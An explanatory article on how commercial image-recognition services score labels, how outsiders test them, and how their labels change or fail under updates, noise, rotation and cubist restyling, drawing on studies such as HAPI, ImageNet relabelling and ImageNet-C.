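# Errors of commercial image-recognition services and what they show about conceptual generalisation

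## What do image-recognition services do, and what is conceptual generalisation?

An image-recognition service is a vision model that a company sells through an online interface. The customer's program sends an image, and the service returns words that describe it, such as "street" or "dog", usually with a confidence score for each. Customers cannot inspect the model itself. They use these services to search photo libraries, tag goods in online shops and screen uploads for nudity or violence. Google Cloud (2015) announced its Cloud Vision service, which labels images, reads text, detects faces and flags inappropriate content. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Clarifai and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++) have sold similar products.

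These services' mistakes affect the customers who rely on them. They are also evidence about whether a system that correctly labels thousands of photographs of chairs has learned what a chair is, or only how photographs of chairs tend to look. This is a question about conceptual generalisation, the ability to apply a concept correctly to instances that differ from familiar ones in ways irrelevant to the concept.

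### One photograph, from upload to answer

A customer who wants labels for a photograph, such as Google's sample picture of a town street at night, uploads the file or sends a link to a copy in cloud storage, and names the analysis required. Google Cloud's options include labels, object positions, faces, landmarks, logos, text and explicit content. Image size also matters. Amazon's service, Rekognition, accepts images as small as 80 pixels a side, but the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* recommend at least 640 by 480 pixels. As a rule of thumb, the smallest object should span 5% of the image's shorter side, or 45 pixels in an image of 1600 by 900.

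Google Cloud returns these labels for the street photograph, each with a confidence score: Street 0.87, Snapshot 0.85, Town 0.85, Night 0.80, Alley 0.71. The labels are of different kinds, since "alley" names a place, "night" names a condition and "snapshot" describes the photograph itself.

The model that produces them is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on a very large collection of images that people have already labelled. A program compares the network's scores with the human labels, then shifts the weights slightly so that the next scores fit better. Collecting and labelling the images is slow and expensive, and sparing customers that job is a large part of what AWS sells.

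Customers cannot see exactly how a service computes its scores, but the textbook method explains much about them. For each label, the network produces a raw number z, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score p between 0 and 1. Training adds a penalty of −log p if the label applies to the image and −log(1 − p) if it does not. If an image contains an alley, the penalty is about 0.1 for an "alley" score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Over many images, the total penalty is lowest when each score matches the label's frequency among training images that the network cannot tell apart. If seven in ten of those images contain an alley, the best score for "alley" is 0.7. The score can therefore approximate a probability, but only for images like those in the training collection.

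Google's sample is consistent with a separate score for each label. Its five scores add up to about 4.1, whereas shares of a single probability would add up to no more than 1. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference page for Rekognition's labelling operation, gives an example in which a photograph of a tulip is labelled "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a score of exactly 99.0562. Three scores calculated independently would be unlikely to match to four decimal places. The software probably copies one score along a hierarchy of labels, in which "car", for example, sits under "vehicle" and "vehicle" under "transportation".

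The companies describe the scores differently too. AWS defines a confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct, whereas Google Cloud describes a scale from no confidence to very high confidence, which is a weaker claim. Google also returns a second number, topicality, for how central a label is to the picture. In an example from an older Google Cloud reference, the confidence that there is a tower may be the same for a close view of the Eiffel Tower and a distant skyline, but "tower" is more relevant to the close view. In the street sample the two numbers are identical to the last digit. An older model may be the reason, because Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* for August 2024 announce a new labelling model that fills in the topicality field correctly.

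Programmers who buy these services often misunderstand how they work. In *Requirements of API Documentation*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) point to complaints on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, where many posters expect software that follows fixed rules and are confused by answers that are predictions from data.

### What the customer sees, and what stays hidden

The service can return only labels that are on its list. Google's list passed 10,000 entries in June 2017, and Amazon's has thousands, with a form for customers to request more. The company decides which labels to include, and it can change them without changing what the model can detect. On 19 February 2020, Google Cloud began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman", on the grounds that appearance does not reveal gender.

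Customers can filter the remaining labels. Amazon's service lets them set a minimum confidence and doesn't return labels that score below it. AWS gives the example of a photograph that yields lighthouse at 98.5, rock at 79.2 and sea at 75.1. With the minimum at 80, the service would return only lighthouse, though the rock and the sea are both in the picture. A lower minimum lets through more true labels but also more false ones. The default is 55 in Amazon's technical reference and 50 in its FAQs. Google's service returns at most ten labels by default. A label may therefore be missing because it scored too low, ranked below the top ten or was never on the service's list, and the customer can't tell which from the output alone.

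Amazon also lets customers send predictions below a chosen confidence score to human reviewers. This catches low-confidence mistakes but misses high-confidence ones, unless the customer also has people check a random sample, which AWS offers as another option.

These services return more than labels. For common objects such as people, cars and dogs, Rekognition adds a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where each instance is, with its own confidence score. Microsoft's Image Analysis offers captions, as well as "dense captions" that describe separate regions of the image. The companies differ in what they offer for faces. Face++'s *Face Detection* advertises estimates of age, gender, emotion and beauty. At its launch, Google's service rated the likelihood of joy and sorrow but did not identify people. According to Microsoft's *Face Detection Operations*, the company has withdrawn estimates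 of emotion and gender and restricts those of age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup to customers with an approved use, because misuse can expose people to stereotyping or unfair denial of services.

### Which services are still on sale in late 2026

IBM was the first to withdraw its service, Watson Visual Recognition. It stopped taking new customers on 7 January 2021 and ended support on 1 December that year, so nobody can now repeat published tests of the service.

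Microsoft will retire the Image Analysis programming interface on 25 September 2028, after which calls to it will fail, and it has urged customers to have a migration plan by 25 September 2026. Microsoft's *What's new in Custom Vision* gives the same 2028 date for Custom Vision, the companion product customers use to train a classifier on their own images. The retirement date for versions 1.0 to 3.1 of the older Computer Vision interface, 13 September 2026, has already passed.

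Google and Amazon are keeping their image-recognition services but have withdrawn or restricted some features. Google Cloud's *Vision API 淘汰項目*, the Chinese edition of its list of withdrawn features, had two entries as of its July 2026 update: celebrity recognition and a text reader that ran on customers' own machines. Both ended in September 2025. According to *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, AWS closed streaming video and bulk image analysis to new customers from 30 April 2026 and left the other features unchanged. Rekognition is also absent from AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of products with an end date that includes announcements from as late as 29 September 2026.

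There is less evidence that Face++ still sells its services. In July 2026 its website carried an undated notice setting monthly free quotas for customers outside China, including 500 calls for face detection and 100 for detecting scenes and objects. These limits on free use suggest that the company still sells access.

Clarifai's services are likely to close, but the evidence rests on a competitor's report. Nebius (2026), an Amsterdam cloud company, announced in May that it was hiring Clarifai's core team and licensing its software for running AI models. Both Nebius and Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026) state that the licence excludes Clarifai's "legacy computer vision models", but neither gives a date for switching those models off. Raidová (2026), in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026*, reports that every Clarifai service would end on 17 July 2026. She is head of marketing at Ximilar,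 a competitor that was trying to win Clarifai's customers, and both companies contradict her statement that Nebius was acquiring Clarifai's models. Clarifai's own post does read like a farewell, with its founder thanking the staff, not all of whom are moving to Nebius, and then the customers.

Multimodal models are among the replacements for these products. They take images and text together and answer in free text, so they need no fixed list of labels. A customer can ask whether a street looks safe to cycle down, even though no label covers that question. For tagging and similar uses of Image Analysis, Microsoft now directs customers to the GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service that also relies on generative AI. Microsoft keeps specialised products for faces and for text in documents.

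It is harder to tell how far this replacement has gone, because Microsoft gives no figures for customers who have moved. fullstackcv's *Cloud Vision APIs*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in April 2026, says that multimodal models have replaced the specialised services for many uses, but that the specialised ones are still cheaper above a million images a day. The guide's rough prices only partly support the claim about cost. Labelling a million images would cost about $1,000 with Amazon and $1,500 with Google, against $5,000 to $20,000 with a leading multimodal model. But a cheap multimodal model would cost between $500 and $2,000, so price alone may not keep customers on the older services for long.

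### A chair from below, in three lines, and in ice

A chair is a seat with a back, for one person. Most photographs of chairs show wooden, metal or upholstered ones, upright, from roughly eye level and often near a table. A model trained on such images may be given a chair photographed from underneath, drawn in three lines or carved from ice. Each is a case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between a model's training images and the images it is given in use or in a test. If P(x, y) is the probability of drawing image x with correct labels y from the training collection, and Q(x, y) is the same probability in use, there is a shift whenever Q differs from P. Shift makes confidence scores less reliable, as well as labels. If labels with a score of 0.7 were right seven times in ten for dining chairs, labels with the same score need not be right that often for ice chairs.

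The three chairs are unusual in different ways. The chair seen from below is unchanged, but the angle alters nearly everything the camera records, so the seat becomes a dark slab and may hide the back. The drawing has no colour, grain or shadow, only an outline. The ice chair has the usual outline but a transparent surface, and it probably stands in a setting where chairs are rare. None of these differences affects whether "chair" is the right word, and people who know what chairs are can usually recognise all three.

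Conceptual generalisation also requires withholding a word when it doesn't apply. If someone saws the seat and back off a dining chair and leaves the four legs standing by the table, the wood, colour and room are unchanged, but there is no longer a chair. A program that answered "chair" to everything would get full marks on a test that contained only strange chairs. Which differences are irrelevant depends on the concept, since a chair made of ice is still a chair but isn't wooden furniture. A drawing of a chair is strictly a picture, so whoever sets the test has to decide beforehand whether "chair" counts as correct.

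An image-recognition service may have three abilities that are easily confused. The first is recognising familiar instances, such as a new photograph of a dining chair much like the thousands in the training collection. The second is tolerating changed pixels. Grain or blur can alter every pixel of that photograph while the chair, the angle and the room stay the same, and a service with this ability still returns "chair". The third is applying the concept to a new kind of instance, such as the ice chair, where the photograph can be perfectly sharp and the difficulty lies entirely in the object. A service may have some of these abilities without the others, and need not acquire them in this order. For example, it could name the ice chair in a clean photograph but fail to recognise the dining chair under a little grain. The view from below falls between the second and third cases, because the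 object is familiar but the image shows hardly any familiar parts.

A distribution shift does not always test conceptual generalisation. A new camera with a different colour balance produces a shift, but recognising a chair in its photographs does not require extending the concept to a new kind of chair. An ice chair is a new kind of instance only for a model that has not trained on ice chairs. If the training images included a few thousand photographs from ice hotels and sculpture festivals, a correct answer shows only that the model recognises something familiar. Outsiders usually cannot check this for a commercial service, because they cannot inspect the training images or the model.

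## How can a service be tested when its model is hidden?

Outsiders can test an image-recognition service without access to the model's weights or training images. They send it images, much as a customer would, and record the answers. They also have to decide what counts as a right answer, and that decision can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### From a set of images to a score

The tester starts with images whose contents people have already labelled. Public collections are convenient and cheap to use. COCO, for example, contains 123,287 photographs in which people have marked objects from 80 categories. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded a price of $15 per 10,000 images for Google's service, so running all of COCO through it would have cost about $185.

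The drawback of public images is that a company may have trained its model on them. Chen and colleagues doubt this happened with the collections they used, because many of the licences forbid commercial use, most services scored well below the 90% or more typical of overfitting, and some scores fell over time. These are reasonable grounds for doubt but not proof. New photographs are safer, but testers who want unusual cases have to seek them out, as the D2O team did.

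The number of images also affects how precisely a test measures accuracy. If a service is right on a share p of n images, chance typically moves that share by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. For a service that is right 80% of the time, this is about 7 percentage points with 30 images and 1 point with 1,650.

The tester queries the service and stores the date, the settings and every label and score it returns. It is best to set the minimum confidence as low as possible, because the tester can apply a higher one later without paying for a second run. With multimodal models, the tester also needs to consider how images are grouped into batches. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on batches of ten images. The model was right 75.8% of the time when batches mixed classes and 86.0% when all ten images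 came from the same class, because it tended to repeat one label for the whole batch.

The tester then matches the service's labels to those in the answer key. Chen and colleagues did this by hand, so that "happy" and "happiness" counted as the same emotion. They also deleted "night" from one collection's answer key because none of the services they tested had that label. Google's sample output now includes it, so the mapping would need revising today. Broader and narrower terms are harder to match, because companies don't always explain how their labels relate. One programmer quoted in *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2020) wanted to know whether Google's "food" includes everything under "produce".

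The tester also needs a threshold, the minimum confidence score for accepting a label. Suppose a false label does harm F, a missed label does harm M, and a score p is the probability that the label is right. Accepting the label then has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and rejecting it has an expected harm of pM. Accepting does less expected harm when p is above F/(F + M). This threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally harmful and 0.9 if a false label is nine times as harmful as a missed one.

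Real scores often aren't probabilities, so this formula is only a starting point. *Threshy* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) describes software that finds thresholds from labelled examples instead. The customer runs the examples through the service and enters the cost of each kind of mistake, and the program searches for a good threshold for each label. One example is an invented tomato farm. A picking robot that misses a ripe tomato will pass it again within days, but the farmer can't sell a tomato picked unripe, so false "ripe" labels cost more. Thresholds don't carry over between models. In another of the paper's examples, harmless emails cluster around a score of 0.12 in one spam filter and 0.65 in another. The tool had not yet been tried with working programmers when the paper was published. Whatever method testers use, they should report accuracy on new images, because a threshold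 looks best on the images used to choose it.

People write the answer key, and they can also take the test themselves, which shows how many of the images are hard for anyone. Comparing their results with the service's is fair only if both face the same question under similar conditions. Finally, the tester repeats the run months later with the same images, settings and map, since the company may have replaced the model.

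### "Mammal 0.97, snout 0.93, cat 0.62"

Suppose a tester sends a sharp photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" in the answer key, and the service returns mammal 0.97, snout 0.93 and cat 0.62.

Under exact matching, only the label "cat" counts as correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the tester accepts all three labels, including "cat", and marks the answer right. At 0.7, "cat" is excluded and the tester marks the same answer wrong. In a stricter version of exact matching, the tester checks only the highest-scoring label, which is "mammal", so the answer is wrong at both thresholds. If the tester also gives credit for broader categories, "mammal" makes the answer right at both.

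| Scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The top label must be "cat" | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Cat" must be among the accepted labels | Right | Wrong |
| "Cat" or a broader category must be among them | Right | Right |

The label "snout" gets no credit under any of these rules. The cat has a snout, but the word names a part of the animal rather than a category that cats belong to.

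The right scoring rule depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone searching a photo library for cats needs the label "cat", so a service that withholds it fails them, though a lower threshold would fix the problem. For a wildlife camera that only has to separate animals from passing cars, "mammal" is good enough. Giving credit for broader categories can also be too generous, because a service could get full marks by answering "mammal" for every cat, dog and horse.

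### Three companies, few shared answers

With real services, exact matching produces very low agreement. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, sent the same images to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in two periods, April to August 2018 and November 2018 to March 2019. They used 30 photographs taken in one afternoon, 1,650 from colleagues' personal libraries and 5,000 from COCO. All three services gave the same top label for 3.3% of the first set, 2.7% of the second and 4.7% of the third. The 3.3% is a single photograph, but agreement was similarly low in the two larger sets. Any two of the services agreed on between 7% and 21% of images.

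Most of this disagreement needn't involve a mistake. For one picture the three top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon", which could all be true. Cummaudo and colleagues compared the words exactly as returned, apart from capital letters, so "car" and "automobile" would count as a disagreement. They measured consistency, not accuracy, so their figures can't show how often any service was wrong. The figures do show that a customer can't swap one service for another and expect the same labels.

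The services' confidence scores also differed. All three chose "food" as the top label for one image, but with scores of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the label scored 0.41, so that service would appear to have missed the food.

The paper calls the services A, B and C to conceal which is which. C returned several labels tied for the top score on between 57% and 82% of images, depending on the set. For a cup of hot chocolate, it returned seven, including "food", "drink", "cup" and "dessert". A tester who expects one top answer has to decide how to handle such ties. C is probably Amazon's service, because the paper gives "Detect Labels" as C's name for the operation, and the ties resemble the identical scores in Amazon's tulip example.

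Differences in vocabulary do not easily explain one result. When the researchers sent service A an image consisting of a single white pixel, its labels included "microwave oven", "sky" and "black", with scores between 0.51 and 0.95. The service also returned "white", but no reasonable mapping of labels would make "microwave oven" correct.

### The same photograph, four months later

During the study, service A changed its top label for 16.2% of the personal photographs and 5.9% of the COCO images. The programming interface stayed the same, so customers had no version number to alert them to the change.

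In *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) compared one service's answers for 6,680 images in November 2018 and March 2019, and found that the top label had changed for 331. They don't name the company, but the printed responses include a topicality score, which suggests it was Google. The new label was more specific in 62 cases ("natural foods" became "granny smith") and more general in 78 ("tennis" became "sports"). In the other 191, it named something else ("neighbourhood" became "blue").

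In November 2018, the service's top label for a sheep photograph was "sheep", with a score of 0.962. By March 2019, the top label was "mammal", and "sheep" had fallen to third place. Someone testing only the top label would conclude that the service had stopped recognising the sheep. But the score for "sheep" had risen to 0.982, so a customer who accepted every label above 0.9 would still have received it.

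Cummaudo and colleagues propose that customers catch such changes by keeping a fixed set of labelled images from their own work and resending it on a schedule. Their software compares the new answers with stored ones and raises an error if they differ by more than a tolerance the customer sets. In their trial the tolerance for scores was only 0.01, so the software flagged the sheep photograph even though the service had given "sheep" a higher score than before. A looser tolerance would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a change that matters. Checking more often costs more, because the company charges for every image.

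### What HAPI found between 2020 and 2022

Telling whether a changed label is an improvement or a new mistake requires knowing the correct answer. HAPI, short for "History of APIs", includes correct answers alongside the services' own. Chen and colleagues collected 1,761,417 answers from commercial services between 2020 and 2022, across six tasks. Three tasks involve images (labelling objects, judging facial emotion and reading Chinese text in photographs), and three involve speech or text (recognising spoken commands, judging the sentiment of a text and finding names in it). Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

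The object-label tests covered Google, Microsoft and the start-up Everypixel in October 2020 and February 2022. Because an image can contain several objects, each answer was scored by overlap, which is the number of labels shared by the service and the answer key divided by the number of different labels in the two together. By this measure, the invented cat scores 1/3 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0 at 0.7. If the tester first discarded "mammal" and "snout" because neither is a COCO category, the score at 0.5 would rise to 1.

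Everypixel's accuracy on COCO fell from 47% to 27%, while Google's rose by about one point and overtook it. Everypixel's average confidence rose as its accuracy fell, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an update removed correct labels because their scores were low. If so, a stricter cut-off, rather than worse recognition, could explain part of the drop. Customers would lose those labels in either case, but only worse recognition would be evidence about what the model had learned.

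Averages can also hide how many answers have changed. If an update corrects eight answers in a hundred and spoils seven, accuracy rises by only one point, though fifteen answers are different. In HAPI, Microsoft's accuracy on one set of 15,339 faces stayed at 71.7% in all three years, although about 3% of its emotion labels changed between rounds. The accuracy of Google's object labels fell by about 1% on one collection of photographs and rose by 3.7% on another. A customer whose images resemble the first collection would have received less accurate labels after an update that improved accuracy on the second.

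Chen and colleagues measured the gap between groups of people by subtracting the accuracy for the worst-served group from the accuracy for the best-served. On the COCO photographs with gender labels, Microsoft had the highest accuracy of the three services and the widest gender gap. Its accuracy rose by 10% between the two rounds, but the gap widened too, so a rising average is poor evidence that a service has become fairer. The score covers every object in the picture, not just the person, so some of the gap may come from the objects if men and women tend to appear with different ones. For facial emotion, where the comparison was by race, Face++ by contrast had both the lowest accuracy and the widest gap.

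When the researchers repeated the object test in August 2022, the labels had hardly changed in six months. The paper reports no later rounds, so its figures for Google describe a product older than Google's August 2024 labelling model.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume that the official labels are correct. Kisel and colleagues checked this for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been a standard test for image classifiers. Each photograph has one official label. Trained annotators went through 31,250 test photographs from 625 of the classes and recorded every ImageNet object they could find. About 38% of the photographs had more than one correct label and 4.3% had none. For a further 9.6%, the official label wasn't among the correct ones.

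Some ImageNet classes overlap or are mislabelled. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The dictionary it takes its classes from defines the first as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the photographs in both classes show the same thing. In the class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered wild species, nearly all the animals are domestic ferrets, so a model that correctly distinguished the two would score lower.

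Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of all five multimodal models in the study. GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and Google's PaliGemma 2 gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 47.9%. The accuracy of conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet hardly changed, probably because they had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects. The best of them, EVA-02, fell from 90.1% to 90.0%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from almost 14 points to under 8. On images where the annotators replaced the official label with a single different one, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%.

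Some of the gains come from lenient scoring. Kisel and colleagues accept any correct label when a photograph has several, which is fair but makes the test easier. They also mark every answer right when a photograph has no valid label. Excluding those photographs lowers PaliGemma 2's corrected score from 47.9% to about 45.6%.

The new labels aren't final either. The annotators reviewed 2,972 disputed photographs a second time, now with four anonymous suggestions: the official label, their own first correction, and the answers of GPT-4o and another model. Where they had first given a photograph a single new label, they now judged that label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. They adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own, in about half. Its answers may have corrected real mistakes, but a plausible suggestion can also sway a tired annotator, and a model that helps to set the labels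 has an advantage when it is tested against them.

### The same model at 43% and 99%

The form of the question can affect a model's score more than the labels do. Kisel and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 625 classes and asked the models to choose among four options. When the three wrong options were picked at random, GPT-4o chose the official label 99.6% of the time. When they were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, its accuracy fell to 90.7%. The paper's summary gives the drop from harder options as 10 to 15%, but its detailed results range from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision, an open model.

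Wrong options aren't necessarily hard to rule out just because their names resemble the right answer. For a photograph of a lens cap, a method based on similar names produced the options swimming cap, bottle cap and shower cap, which few people would confuse with a lens cap.

When the models had to choose from all 1,000 class names, GPT-4o was right on about 75% of the same photographs. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43%, down from 99% with random options, partly because it often gave answers that weren't on the list. On the full set of photographs, these made up 27% of its answers. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong, but Kisel and colleagues used a language model to match each one to the class name closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Letting it answer freely and matching its answers in the same way raised the figure to 62.0%. GPT-4o gave answers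 outside the list far less often, and matching raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

These results are for particular versions, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may follow lists better. Scoring free text remains a problem because someone has to decide which words count as correct.

### Which failures belong to the test?

A tester who has stored a service's full responses can score them again under different rules to check whether an error came from the scoring. If the error disappears when "automobile" counts as "car", when the answer key lists every object in the picture or when the confidence threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the original score understated what the model could recognise. Such an error isn't evidence that the model can't tell a car from something else, though it may still matter to a customer whose software searches for the exact word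 "car".

Tests can also produce false successes, so even a score of 99% can be weak evidence that a model has a concept, just as a missing synonym is weak evidence that it lacks one. When a question offers four random options, a model can find the right answer by ruling out three absurd ones. When a batch contains ten images from one class, the model can copy one correct answer nine times.

Some answers are wrong under any reasonable scoring rule. One ImageNet photograph has the official label "sunglasses", and the annotators added "T-shirt" and "bubble". GPT-4o answered "scuba diver", which matches none of these labels. About half of the relabelled photographs contain only one ImageNet object, and the annotators agreed with its official label. GPT-4o was wrong on 14% of these, even after the researchers had matched its off-list answers to the nearest class. A few of those errors may come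 from the matching, but bad labels and crowded pictures can't explain the rest.

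## What happens when the image is noisy, rotated or restyled?

If someone scatters random specks over a photograph of a teapot, the right label is still "teapot". Noise is fairly easy to test with because the label for the clean photograph still applies. Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression are all kinds of corruption, changes that lower an image's quality but leave its content recognisable to people. Rotating or restyling a photograph, however, sometimes changes the right label.

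### From "teapot" to "biology"

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's service through its demonstration page on 7 April 2017, mostly with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. A colour photograph stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Impulse noise of density p sets each number to 0 with probability p/2, sets it to 255 with probability p/2 and otherwise leaves it alone. Because the density applies to each number separately, a density of 14.25% alters at least one number in about 37% of pixels (1 − 0.8575³).

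The researchers added noise to each photograph in steps of 5 percentage points, starting at 5%, until the service returned completely different labels. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10% noise and an aeroplane "bird" at 20%. The true average is probably a little lower, because steps of 5 points can overshoot the level at which the labels change. Some correct labels may also have disappeared well before the last one did.

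Hosseini and colleagues then cleaned the noisy images with a filter before sending them to the service. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a filter can detect an isolated black or white speck and replace it with a weighted average of the values around it. In their main example, the service gave a clean photograph eight labels, including "mammal" (92%), "gazelle" (91%) and "antelope" (83%). With 10% noise, it returned only "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". After filtering, it returned all eight original labels, each within one percentage point of its earlier score.

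The noisy image therefore still contained enough information to identify a gazelle, and the service had labels for gazelles, but the specks stopped the model from using either. This is good evidence that a model can fail on a noisy image even when it has the relevant concept.

The paper says filtering restored "mostly the same" labels for its other images too, but gives no percentage. The researchers also knew which noise they had added and picked a filter to suit it, whereas a customer with poor photographs would have to guess. They judged for themselves that people could still recognise the noisy images, which is easy to accept at 10% noise but less certain at 35%.

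These figures predate Google's August 2024 labelling model.

Amazon's and Microsoft's services had similar trouble a year later. Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018), in *CURE-OR*, photographed 100 everyday objects with five cameras and used software to darken, overexpose, blur, shrink or speckle the pictures, or to overlay simulated lens dirt. Each service labelled 230,000 images, and an answer counted as right if a correct label was among the top five. Shrinking the images reduced accuracy the least. Blur, salt-and-pepper noise and one pattern of lens dirt reduced it the most, to below 1% for Amazon and below 0.1% for Microsoft. Temel and colleagues point out that these effects destroy edges and other structure, which shrinking mostly preserves.

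The lowest scores presumably come from the strongest level of each effect. The team generally set that level so that people could hardly recognise the objects either, so a score near zero there doesn't show that the services did worse than people. Unfamiliar objects don't explain the drop, because the team had chosen 23 objects for each service that the service often identified correctly in clean photographs.

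### Turning the picture

Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, rotated 100 street photographs through a full circle in steps of 3 degrees. Google's service returned fewer high-confidence labels at small angles than for the upright picture, and at large angles most of the high-confidence labels disappeared.

Their error measure weights each label on the upright photograph in proportion to its confidence score, with the weights adding up to 100. A label returned for the altered image keeps its full weight if its score is at least as high as before, and a proportionate part if the score is lower. A missing label keeps none. The error is the total weight lost. In the paper's worked example, five of eight labels are returned and keep a total of 63.8 points, so the error is 36.2%. The three missing labels, "number",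 "brand" and "black and white", account for 33.6 points of that error.

This measures change in the labels, which may or may not be a mistake. Apte and colleagues present two such changes as mislabelling. One photograph went from "landmark" to "architecture" when rotated by 120 degrees, and another went from "metropolitan area" to "architecture" at 315 degrees. But "architecture" can be true of a city street, and the service may only have become less specific. A new label that was true but absent from the original list would earn no credit.

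The rotated pictures also had black padding around them, so the tilted street, the black border or both could have changed the service's labels. Apte and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the angle, turn the picture upright and trim the border, after which Google's labels were mostly the same as before. This helps customers with crooked photographs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rotation from that of the border. Testing quarter-turns and half-turns would separate them, because those rotations need no padding.

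Rotating a picture can change the right answer, and some pictures have no single right answer to begin with. In March 2019, according to Packt, a publisher of programming books, the optics researcher Janelle Shane sent Google's service the rabbit-duck figure, a drawing in which the rabbit's ears double as the duck's bill. The service labelled it "rabbit" at one angle and "duck" at another. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, tried a series of angles and found that the answer depended on the orientation. He suspected that the ducks and rabbits in the training images tended to face particular ways.

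Some commenters on Reddit saw this as a bias in the model, while others replied that the artist had drawn both animals and that a system able to find both was doing well. Both views can be right, because a bias in the training images could determine which of the two legitimate readings the model gives at each angle. For a tester, a changed answer is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same, as it does for a teapot on its side but not for a 6, which becomes a 9 after half a turn.

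Turning an object in front of the camera changes which parts are visible, whereas rotating a photograph of it hides nothing unless the software crops the image. Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2019), in *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions*, found that Amazon's and Microsoft's services did best on front views and worst on overhead views, which hide many of an object's distinctive features.

### A cat or a crazy quilt?

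In 2018, researchers at the company UnifyID tested IBM's Watson Visual Recognition on cat photographs altered to look cubist. As VentureBeat reported, they used a neural network that could apply the style at different strengths. At strengths from 0 (the untouched photograph) to 0.1, Watson returned "cat" with 97 to 99% confidence. As the strength rose, its labels changed to "cellophane", "moth" and "invertebrate". The team then restyled 200 randomly chosen cat photographs, and Watson failed on more than 97.5% of them. Its usual labels were "crazy quilt", "camouflage", "mosaic" and "patchwork".

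Those labels aren't as absurd as "moth". A cubist cat keeps its outline, but coloured facets replace its fur, so "patchwork" is a fair description. Services label the look of a picture as well as its subject, as Google's did with "snapshot". Vinay Prabhu, UnifyID's principal machine learning scientist, said the aim was not to berate IBM's product, and that it is often unclear what counts as misclassification when a service returns loose tags. It would help to score separately whether "cat" is missing and whether the returned labels are false. Watson clearly did badly on the first measure, but "mosaic" deserves more leniency than "moth" on the second.

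VentureBeat doesn't report how strongly the 200 cat images were stylised, so the 97.5% is hard to interpret. Nobody can rerun the test at a known strength because the service has closed.

### Fifteen corruptions, five strengths

When every team chooses its own kinds and amounts of damage, their results are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, offered a standard set called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test photographs:

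- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of image corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Researchers are supposed to test on these images and never train on them.

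Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, an early and fairly weak network. For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

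Suppose a model gets 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85% of images wrong at five increasing levels of fog, while AlexNet gets 50, 60, 72, 84 and 94% wrong. (These numbers are invented.) The sums are 280 and 360, so the model's corruption error for fog is 280/360, or about 78%. Suppose also that the model gets 24% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong. Subtracting the clean error at each fog level leaves totals of 160 for the model and 140 for AlexNet, a ratio of about 114%. Fog therefore raises the model's error rate more than it raises AlexNet's, and the model makes fewer mistakes in fog only because it makes fewer on clean images.

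ResNet-50 is a much more accurate network than AlexNet. Its corruption errors, as a percentage of AlexNet's, ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, with a mean of 76.7%. When each network's error on clean images was subtracted before the comparison, the mean was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had barely changed robustness itself. Some larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2% before the subtraction and 80.1% after it. Adding restyled images to ResNet-50's ordinary training photographs cut its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

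Even slight changes to an image could alter the answer. When a photograph was gradually rescaled over a sequence of frames, ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its top answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

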